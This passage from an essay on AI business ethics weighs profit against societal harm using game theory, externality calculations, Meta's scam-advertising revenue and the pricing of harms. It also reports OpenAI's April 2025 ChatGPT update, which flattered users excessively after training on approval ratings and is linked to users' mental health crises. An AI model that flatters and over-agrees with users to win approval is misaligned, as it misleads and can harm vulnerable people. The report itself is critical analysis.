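| Heads | Heads | $2 | $2 |
| Heads | Tails | −$3 | $3 |
| Tails | Heads | $3 | −$3 |
| Tails | Tails | $1 | $1 |

You earn more by showing tails whatever the other player does. So does the other player, so two self-interested people end up with $1 each when they could have had $2 each. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in the theory of rational choice.

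Gauthier also gives an example with ten people, which can be applied to an industry. Suppose each of ten AI firms can spend $5 million on testing, and each firm that does so raises public trust enough to bring each of the ten firms $1 million. If every firm tests, each receives $10 million and makes $5 million after costs. But a firm's own testing brings it only $1 million, so it is $4 million better off not testing, however many of the others do. A business case can therefore hold for an industry as a whole even when it doesn't hold for any single firm.

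Hobbes's solution is a ruler who punishes people for breaking their agreements. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) relies less on punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier proposed that rational people would become "constrained maximizers", who keep their agreements with others disposed to do the same. Because such people can trust one another, they gain benefits that cheats miss. They follow the rules they would accept in a bargain where each person compares what they give up with the best they could have hoped for. The rational bargain keeps the largest of these relative concessions as small as possible.

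How well this works depends on whether people can recognise a cheat. In the coin game, suppose that your partner is a constrained maximizer who always recognises another one, and who spots a cheat with probability *q*. If you are honest, you get $2. If you cheat, you get $3 when your partner is fooled and $1 when your partner sees through you. Cheating is the worse choice when:

$$3(1-q)+q<2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

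Honesty is profitable only if the partner catches cheating more than half the time. A client that audits a hiring model every year may well catch that much, but a person whose voice recordings a company has quietly kept probably will not.

Some critics doubt that a self-interested person could become a constrained maximizer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jean Hampton argued that if self-interest leads people to break agreements before they have a social contract, it will lead them to break the contract as well. Gauthier later gave up the idea that a rational act must maximize the agent's own benefit. Paul Hurley, reviewing Gauthier's late essays in *Rational Deliberation*, describes a comparison with friendship. A person who is kind to friends only for the benefits does not really have friends, and so misses the benefits. Hurley reports that Gauthier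 thought morality likewise benefits only people who treat a promise as a reason to act, without first asking what they will gain by keeping it.

If that is right, a firm following the most sophisticated version of the business case would want executives who don't decide by it. The firm earns deep trust by testing its models out of a duty to give applicants a fair hearing, and the profit follows. Even Hobbes, who based justice on self-preservation, thought that people who behave justly only out of fear are not just, because they are guided by the "apparent benefit" of what they do.

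The harder problem is that some people have nothing to bargain with. On Gauthier's approach, it is rational to bargain only with those who can help or harm you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threatens to leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, and calls the problem serious. Suppose a government buys an AI model that ranks asylum claims. The applicants cannot buy a rival product or vote, and few can afford to sue, so a self-interested developer has little reason to include them in any bargain.

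Defenders of the approach have tried to include such people. Some argue that most disabled people can contribute if society accommodates them, and that everyone would want insurance against becoming disabled. Another proposal is that a person with bargaining power can insist on protection for someone without it. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. The job applicants in the earlier example are in much the same position as Rosko. The firm treats them fairly because a client insists, so they are protected only as long as the client cares.

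### Prichard's objection

Prichard argues that it is a mistake to look for a self-interested reason to be moral. Suppose people ask why they should keep a promise that will cost them money, and someone proves that keeping it will make them happier. Prichard says this answer "only makes us want to keep" the promise and does not show that we ought to. Similarly, a business case for a bias test can make an executive want to run it, but it does not establish whether the company owes it to applicants to run the test.

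The objection also applies to some of the arguments that Bowles recommends in place of profit. One is that people lose some of their integrity, or wholeness, when their professional decisions conflict with their personal morals. Another is to consider how a decision would look as headline news. Both can make managers think harder, but managers who act on them may still be putting their self-image or reputation ahead of the applicants.

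Prichard thought that people recognise an obligation directly once they understand the situation, much as they see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He held that argument cannot prove the obligation, and he calls the demand for proof "illegitimate". But people may need to learn more facts before they can recognise it. Someone may see nothing wrong with telling a story until they realise that it will hurt a listener. Similarly, an executive may see nothing wrong with launching a hiring model until an engineer explains that it rejects qualified women.

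This account is weakest when people agree on the facts but disagree about what they ought to do. If two executives both know whom a model harms, and only one feels any obligation, Prichard has no argument to offer the one who doesn't. Gauthier can offer that executive a reason to cooperate, but only with people who can return the favour, and applicants usually can't. Prichard still seems right that their claim to fair treatment does not depend on whether honouring it is profitable.

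### Three meanings of "transcend"

According to the Finnish study, the importance of ethical requirements should "transcend" financial value. "Transcend" could mean that ethical requirements still apply when meeting them is unprofitable, that they can outweigh profit, or that a company may never trade them for profit. The table applies each meaning to an executive who could make extra money by dropping a bias test.

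| View | Dropping the test earns $10,000 | Dropping the test earns $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics matters only when it pays | Drop the test | Drop the test |
| Ethics keeps its force when it does not pay | There is a reason to keep the test, which may or may not win | The same |
| Ethics can outweigh profit | Keep the test, if the harm is serious | Possibly drop it |
| Ethics may never be traded for profit | Keep the test | Keep the test |

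Bowles's and Prichard's arguments both support the claim that ethical reasons still count when acting on them is unprofitable, but neither shows how much they count. One clear case is enough to show that ethics can outweigh profit, and such cases are easy to find. For example, few people would say that $10,000 justifies knowingly rejecting qualified women.

The strictest meaning makes ethics a side constraint, a limit on what a company may do in pursuit of profit. This is plausible for some requirements. A company should not knowingly sell a hiring model that discriminates, whatever the price. It is much less plausible as a rule about spending, because a limit on conduct can't set the whole ethics budget. Engineers can always make a bias test more thorough, and no company can pay for unlimited testing, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Someone also has to decide how much to spend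 on reducing the electricity a model uses.

Agbese and colleagues probably meant something milder. They say executives need to "include these aspects" when they assess ethical requirements, which suggests that executives should weigh them alongside profit. The normative claim is well supported on this reading, but whether anyone can count human values and profits together is a separate question.

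### What citing profit says about an executive

Executives who focus on profit might understand societal impact and give it little weight, or they might care about it and talk about profit because that is how budgets get approved. The diagnostic claim, that a focus on profit is a sign that executives misunderstand societal impact, leaves out both possibilities.

The interviews contain remarks that fit each explanation. One chief executive did not claim "extensive knowledge specific to AI" but tried to act on the company's moral principles, which suggests goodwill with limited understanding. The consultant who would build only what customers demanded could have known exactly whom the product affected. A telecommunications manager thought ethical requirements would fit most naturally into the frameworks companies already use for business risks, which sounds like advice on getting them approved.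 The consumer electronics executive who recommended advertising AI ethics also said that it "adds value in the moral sense", so that person plainly knew the difference between moral and financial value.

The study's design also encouraged interviewees to talk about money. One of its themes was how to raise the value of ethical requirements to match the measures managers already use. An interviewee asked about that will naturally mention profitability, whatever else they believe.

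Agbese and colleagues also cite an explanation other than ignorance. They report the researcher Thilo Hagendorff's view that managers are eager to profit from AI but unwilling to adopt ethical principles for it. Similarly, Bowles writes from consulting experience that middle and senior managers often dismiss moral arguments as naive and value only business outcomes, though top leaders do so less. Bowles supplies clients with financial arguments but believes that ethics is about more than money.

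Citing profit is weak evidence that an executive misunderstands societal impact, because executives who understand it are likely to cite profit too. Suppose that 40 out of 100 executives misunderstand societal impact, and that 90% of them justify AI ethics by its profits, as do 80% of the other 60. Then 84 executives cite profit, and 36 of those, or 43%, misunderstand. Hearing an executive cite profit therefore raises the probability that they misunderstand from 40% to 43%. The researchers' claim that citing profit "may indicate" misunderstanding is cautious enough to be consistent with this, but the inference is too weak to support a judgement about any particular executive, or about executives in general.

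Better evidence would come from asking executives directly whom their product affects and what could go wrong for those people. To find out whether they care, a researcher could offer them two equally profitable plans, one of which does less harm, and raise the profit on the more harmful plan until they switch. The researcher could also compare what they say in a budget meeting with what they approve when nobody asks for a financial case.

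The explanations call for different responses. An executive who misunderstands needs information about the people affected. One who understands but does not care will probably need a stronger incentive, or a duty that someone else can enforce. An executive who argues from profit to get funding for work they already believe in may need none of these, unless repeating the argument changes what they or their colleagues care about.

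## Where profit and societal impact come apart

A company can profit from a product that does serious harm if the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a company's action on others, good or bad, that does not appear in its accounts. When a fraudster uses an AI-written advertisement to steal someone's savings, the victim loses the money and the website that carried the advertisement keeps its fee. By contrast, a company that publishes its method for testing hiring models helps applicants at rival firms, who pay it nothing.

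A company usually bears some of the harm it does, through lost customers, lawsuits, fines or staff who resign. The larger that share, the more harm the company can profitably prevent.

### How much prevention is profitable

Suppose that by spending *x* million dollars on prevention, a company can avert harm worth 20√*x* million. The square root means that prevention has diminishing returns. The first million averts $20 million of harm, while the hundredth averts only about $1 million. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the company bears, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Its gain from prevention is the harm it no longer has to bear, minus what it spends:

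$$20s\sqrt{x}-x$$

The gain is largest when one more dollar of spending saves the company exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$\frac{10s}{\sqrt{x}}-1=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sqrt{x}=10s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=100s^2$$

The harm averted is then 20 × 10*s*, or 200*s* million dollars.

| Share of harm the company bears | It spends | Harm averted | Harm averted minus spending |
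|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100m | $200m | $100m |
| Half | $25m | $100m | $75m |
| A fifth | $4m | $40m | $36m |
| A fiftieth | $0.04m | $4m | $3.96m |

The company that bears a fifth of the harm makes more profit by spending $4 million than by spending $100 million. The extra $96 million would avert another $160 million of harm, but only $32 million of that would have been the company's own loss.

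Part of this result holds for any curve with diminishing returns. Bearing a smaller share of the harm never makes it profitable for a company to spend more on preventing it. For example, a company that bears a fifth of the harm will turn down any measure that averts less than $5 of harm per dollar spent, although society as a whole benefits from any measure that averts more than $1.

The size of the effect depends on the curve. If prevention averted harm worth 100 ln(1 + *x*) million dollars instead, the company would spend 100*s* − 1 million, which is $99 million if it bears all the harm and $19 million if it bears a fifth. Spending $19 million would still avert about 65% as much harm as spending $99 million, compared with 20% on the original curve. Other safeguards are all or nothing. A company will buy one that costs $10 million and averts $30 million of harm only if it bears more than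 a third of the harm. Since nobody knows the true curve for most AI harms, the calculation shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

It also leaves out the revenue a company may lose by stopping harmful uses of its product. If averting a dollar of harm costs 10 cents in lost sales, a company that bears 20% of the harm will act as if it bore 10%, and on the original curve it will spend $1 million. If averting a dollar of harm costs 20 cents or more in lost sales, it will spend nothing.

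### What makes the share small

People who are not customers cannot punish a company by taking their business elsewhere. With AI, a fraudster can easily make a video of a real person recommending a fake investment, and that person may never have paid anything to the platform that runs it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports on a suit over fake investment advertisements using the faces of real financial advisers. Meta's defence is Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. If that defence succeeds, Meta will owe the advisers nothing.

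Harm that is hard to trace has a similar effect. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model sees only her own rejection, which looks just like a fair one. Only someone with access to thousands of decisions could find the pattern. If one victim in ten discovers the bias, and the company compensates only those people, it pays for a tenth of the harm.

Delay also weakens the financial incentive to prevent harm. Children who grow up with AI companions might have trouble making friends, but it could take ten years to find out. Even a company that expected to pay for all the harm would discount the future cost. At 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years counts as about 39 cents, so on the original curve the company would spend about $15 million instead of $100 million. An executive who plans to leave in four years has even less reason to spend the money, since a successor will face the lawsuits.

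Finally, a disaster can cost more than the company owns. Suppose a start-up with assets of $1 billion releases an AI agent that could shut down a power grid and cause $50 billion of damage. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the company bears at most a fiftieth of the damage. On the original curve, it would spend $40,000 on prevention, although $100 million would be best for society.

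These conditions can combine. If one victim in ten traces the harm to the company, and the company pays ten years later, the payment is worth about 4% of the harm in today's money.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising. Its main customers are therefore advertisers, some of whom are fraudsters. In November 2025, Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz described internal documents in which Meta's staff estimated how much the company earned from fraudulent advertisers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and several that followed.

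In late 2024 staff projected that advertisements for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products, would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them every day.

Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more to advertise. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the surcharge was meant to make these advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. But Meta also earned more from each suspicious advertisement it sold.

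In the first half of 2025, managers at Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, the limit would have allowed it to remove less than 4% of that income.

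Staff were certain that Meta would be fined and expected fines of up to $1 billion. In a document from November 2024, they wrote that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. If fines had been the only cost, Meta would have lost money by removing these advertisements. Scams can also drive away users and honest advertisers, and Meta acted on that risk. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because these scams might upset advertisers, who had far more influence over Meta than a pensioner who lost money to an unknown investment firm.

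Stone said that the documents "present a selective view". According to Stone, the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and the true figure was lower, but Stone would not give it. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Stone also denied that Meta acted only when regulators forced it to, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Some of the documents support Meta's claim that it wanted to improve, because they show that executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

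Reuters chose which documents to describe, and outsiders cannot check the estimates in them. But even if revenue from high-risk scams were only a third of the estimated $7 billion, it would still be more than twice the largest penalty that staff expected.

The documents also count against the claim that executives who focus on profit are far from understanding societal impact. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Seven months earlier, executives had proposed to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta concentrate its scam enforcement on countries where it feared regulators would soon act. People at Meta had measured the harm, but the company still set its priorities largely by what the harm might cost it.

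### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta could have reduced fraud by verifying the identity of every advertiser. According to the documents, it could have introduced these checks in any country in less than six weeks. Staff estimated that they would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue by blocking advertisers. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach $7.9 billion a year. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

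Taiwan did require verification. Regulators there told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan. Meta complied before the deadline. Taiwan's government later reported that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96%, although it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system for scanning advertisements. In tests in the markets that required verification, Meta found an immediate fall in scam advertisements of up to 29%.

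However, Meta's systems then showed the blocked advertisements more often in countries other than Taiwan, where the fines did not apply. This recovered much of the lost revenue, but staff noted that it also moved the harm to those countries.

A company can also reduce the share of harm it bears by making the harm harder to detect. When Meta feared that Japan would require verification, its staff worked out which terms people there used to search its public advertisement library for scams. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. They described the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that advertisements deleted from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms, so the searches did protect some users. But Meta was targeting the scams a regulator might see, which were not necessarily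 the most harmful ones.

### What has happened since

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would expand verification so that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Meta also reported removing more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had complained. This count doesn't measure how many other scam advertisements users saw.

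Meta's legal costs may also rise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state sued in October, after suits by the Consumer Federation of America in April and Santa Clara County in May. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. Horwitz had found something similar in November 2025, after creating a test advertisement that promised returns of 10% a week. Meta's AI offered ten alternative versions, and one piece of suggested text promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued in a motion to dismiss a suit over scam advertisements that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

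The largest potential penalty is in Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily concluded that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk from scam advertisements, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its global annual revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, and its 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The maximum fine would be about $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion that staff had expected, though regulators often impose less than the maximum.

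### When customers can see the harm

Profit and societal impact align most reliably when the people a product harms are its customers, notice the harm quickly, know its cause and can switch to another product. OpenAI faced roughly this situation in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of a ChatGPT update on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

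After an update to ChatGPT, users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw the update. The flaw was obvious and embarrassing, and fixing it was good for both the users and the company.

A week after the release, OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this had probably helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had no test for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

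The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Either way, OpenAI had measured how much users liked the update but had only an impression of what was wrong with it.

The less visible harm lasted longer. OpenAI went back to its late March version, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well. Going back further would have lost recent improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

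We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. But researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Either way, daily use is a poor measure of whether people are benefiting, because someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day while becoming increasingly deluded would count as a success.

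In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which outside experts considered safer. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition was intense. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Within about two months, managers had noticed that a safer product might be less popular, which gave them a commercial reason to reconsider how it behaved. This does not prove that OpenAI accepted more harm in return for more users. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and it had recently added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents. Lawsuits have since made the harm more expensive for OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general announced eight on a single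 day in October 2026.

### Meta's chatbots and teenagers

According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The documents come from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Staff recorded in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed, but still wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls", but Zuckerberg rejected the idea, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for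 AI chatbots*.

Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global policy, warned that sexual conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and provoke a public backlash. The warning was partly a business case, since a backlash would hurt Meta too, but that does not seem to have been enough.

The messages in the filing concern safety and "choice", while the evidence about engagement comes mainly from people who worked on the product. In articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes site, current and former employees told Horwitz that Meta's chatbot rules reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said Zuckerberg had complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on those remarks. Stone said New Mexico had relied on selected documents.

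Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children until August 2025, when the company deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passage an error and said it was inconsistent with the company's policies, but Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

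## Whether human values can be entered in a financial account

To make a company pay for the harm it does, someone has to put a figure on that harm. This is easy when a fraudster steals someone's savings, because the loss is money. It is harder when a bank wrongly turns down a loan. The applicant may pay a few hundred dollars more in interest elsewhere, or may lose the chance to buy a house near a sick parent.

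Consider a bank that must choose one of three credit models. A wrong refusal means turning down someone who would have repaid.

| Model | Profit a year | Wrong refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 4,000 |
| B | $8 million | 1,000 |
| C | $3 million | 800 |

The profit figures already include the interest the bank loses by turning away good borrowers, but not the harm to the applicants it refuses. An executive who wants to count both could put a price on the harm from each refusal and subtract it from profit, but several philosophers have argued that some values have no price.

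### Price and dignity

Kant held that a thing has a price if something else of equal worth can replace it, and that whatever is above all price has dignity. A bank can replace a broken server with a similar one and lose nothing, but it cannot make up for cheating one applicant by being generous to another, because people are not interchangeable in this way.

Bader's *The dignity of humanity* argues that Kant's "humanity" is better understood as a status than as a value. A principle of action must be able to hold for everyone who has this status. On this reading, an executive should ask whether the bank's way of treating applicants could be a rule for everyone, including the applicants, rather than look for a figure, however large, that represents an applicant's dignity.

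That question rules out some conduct, such as lying to people about why the bank refused them. It does not obviously help the bank choose between B and C, since both models make mistakes that no one intends and the bank has to decide how much to spend on avoiding them.

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) gives a broader reason for resisting prices. She argues that people value things in different ways, not just in different amounts. For example, they use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child. Market prices suit things that people properly value by using them, but treating everything as something to use can express the wrong attitude. Suppose the bank sent every wrongly refused applicant $1,000 and no explanation. The money might cover their losses, but the bank would still have failed to treat them as people entitled to reasons. Anderson's view therefore supports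 explanations and a right of appeal, which the bank could offer whichever model it chose.

### Values without a common scale

Another argument is that profit and fair treatment cannot be measured on the same scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

Imagine an executive who thinks hard about B and C and concludes that neither is better. B earns $5 million more, and C spares 200 people. If the two were equally good, any improvement to B would make it the better option. Writing B⁺ for model B with an extra $1,000 of profit:

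$$B\sim C \ \text{ and } \ B^{+}\succ B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B^{+}\succ C$$

Here ∼ means "is exactly as good as" and ≻ means "is better than". But an executive who was torn between B and C will probably still be torn after hearing about the extra $1,000. In that case, B and C were not equally good, and no single scale can rank them.

A sceptic will reply that the executive is just uncertain, and that someone who knew exactly what happened to those 200 people might see at once that C was better, or that B was. This is somewhat plausible, because executives usually know little about the people their products affect. Raz also argues that refusing to exchange a friendship for money is part of being a friend, so a person who would accept the right sum does not have that kind of friendship. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being torn between options. It is convincing about friends,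 but it may not apply to a bank and its applicants, who are strangers meeting to do business.

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and incomparable if nothing can be said about how they compare. There is no unit of creativity for ranking Mozart against Michelangelo, yet both were clearly more creative than a hopeless painter. Similarly, the bank may have no common unit for profit and unfair treatment, but it would plainly be wrong to refuse 3,000 more good applicants for an extra dollar. Chang proposes that options such as Mozart and Michelangelo can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. If B and C are on a par, the executive can reasonably choose either, but cannot settle the choice by calculation.

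### The price implied by a choice

Economists reply that the bank's choice will set a price on wrong refusals whether or not the bank writes one down. If it chooses B over A, it gives up $2 million to spare 3,000 people a wrong refusal, or about $667 each. If it then rejects C, it declines to spend $5 million to spare another 200 people, or $25,000 each. These choices imply that the bank values avoiding a wrong refusal at between about $667 and $25,000.

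Implied prices can reveal waste. If the bank spends $40,000 to prevent each wrong refusal of a mortgage but won't spend $2,000 to prevent one of a car loan, it could prevent more wrong refusals by moving some of the mortgage money to car loans. This is a good reason to calculate implied prices, but it doesn't show that the bank based its choices on them, just as a woman who pays $600 to fly to a friend's funeral has not decided that the friendship is worth at least $600.

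Governments use the same method for deaths. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount that people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk, so that one of them can be expected to die, and that each would pay $900 to remove it. Then:

$$\text{VSL}=\frac{\$900}{1/10{,}000}=\$9\text{ million}$$

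A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million means that a group of people would together pay $9 million for a reduction in risk that is expected to prevent one death among them. No one in the group has agreed to die for that sum, and no one knows whose death would be prevented. Economists mostly estimate the VSL from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used a figure of $9.2 million in 2014.

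Refusing to use such a figure can leave people worse protected. In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on informing workers about hazardous chemicals. The agency thought lives too sacred to price, so it counted only the earnings and medical costs that the rule would save. On that basis the rule cost more than it was worth, and the White House budget office rejected it. In a second analysis, which used a VSL of $3 million, about ten times the agency's figure per death, the benefits exceeded the costs. The Reagan administration then approved the rule.

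But the VSL depends on moral choices too. Richer people will pay more for safety, so a VSL based on each person's own willingness to pay would give the rich more protection. Agencies generally avoid this by using one average for everyone, which is a decision about equality that can't be derived from wage studies. The Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 65 at 37% less, but dropped the idea after a public outcry. Anderson also doubts that wages reveal how workers value their lives, since many take dangerous jobs because they have families to support and few alternatives.

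The method is also difficult to apply to the bank. A worker who takes a risk for higher pay has at least agreed to it and receives the money. Loan applicants have not agreed to any such exchange, and the bank keeps the profit from a model that makes more mistakes.

### Choosing between the three credit models

If each wrong refusal has a price of *p* dollars, the bank can find the prices at which its choice changes by setting the totals equal. For A and B, and then for B and C:

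$$10{,}000{,}000-4{,}000p=8{,}000{,}000-1{,}000p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx 667$$

$$8{,}000{,}000-1{,}000p=3{,}000{,}000-800p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=25{,}000$$

A is best at any price below about $667, B between $667 and $25,000, and C above $25,000. Other rules do without a price:

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | A | It earns $10 million |
| Each refusal costs $500 | A | $8 million after the deduction, against $7.5 million for B |
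| Each refusal costs $5,000 | B | $3 million after the deduction, against a loss of $1 million for C |
| Each refusal costs $30,000 | C | A loss of $21 million, against $22 million for B |
| Highest profit with at most 1,000 refusals | B | A breaks the limit, and C earns less |
| Fewest refusals, then highest profit | C | It refuses 800 |

If each refusal is counted as $30,000 of harm, all three models do more harm than they earn. The example still assumes that the bank has to use one of them, because loan officers also turn down good applicants and a bank that stopped lending would refuse everyone.

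Putting a price on refusals hides the moral judgement behind that price. An analyst who counts only the extra interest that refused applicants pay elsewhere might price each refusal at $600. The executive would then see a net value of $7.6 million for A and $7.4 million for B, and would probably approve A. If the analyst added $100 per refusal for distress, B would have the higher net value. The executive could not see from the two totals that 3,000 refusals depended on whether distress was counted.

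Setting a cap requires the same judgement, although a cap seems more principled because it treats a certain level of harm as something the bank may not trade for profit. If the bank lowered its cap from 1,000 refusals to 999, it would have to switch from B to C and give up $5 million. Whoever chose 1,000 may have done so because they already wanted B. The rule that puts refusals first doesn't require choosing a number, but it gives profit almost no weight. It would still favour C if B earned $8 billion and refused 801 people.

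In this example, the executive does not need an exact price for a wrong refusal, only to decide whether the harm it does is worth between $667 and $25,000. Many people who could never agree on a figure could agree on whether the harm falls in that range, including some who think that fairness and money have no common scale. An analyst can help by showing the executive the trade itself, $2 million against 3,000 refusals, as well as the net totals.

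### Side constraints when harm is only a risk

The ban on knowing discrimination is a side constraint, so it stays outside this calculation. If A refused the extra 3,000 people because they were women, the bank should not use A. The bank would have a much better case for weighing the refusals against profit if they were honest mistakes spread across all kinds of applicants.

Side constraints are harder to apply when a product only might harm someone. A rule against exposing people to any risk would forbid cars, medicines and lending, but one that applied only when harm was certain would permit too much. If a million people use a device that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each of them, about 100 will die, although each user will almost certainly survive.

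One solution is to limit the risk that a company may impose on any one person. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as roughly the most an industry may impose on a member of the public, and about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The English Court of Appeal explained what this means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a collapsing mine roadway killed a miner. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

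If the bank had a duty like this, and a wrong refusal did $5,000 of harm, it would have to move from A to B, which costs only $667 per refusal avoided. Moving from B to C costs $25,000 per refusal avoided, five times the harm. The bank could stop at B if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the harm, but would have to adopt C if it means more than ten times. The rule still requires a price for the harm, and it also requires a multiplier. Its advantage is that the bank has to justify leaving people at risk, and close cases go in the applicants' favour.

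### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The Ford Pinto case is the best-known example of a company pricing lives, but people often get it wrong. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

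In the popular story, Ford had calculated that settling with burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair to the Pinto. The figures come from an internal memorandum, which appeared in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
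| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5m** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5m** |

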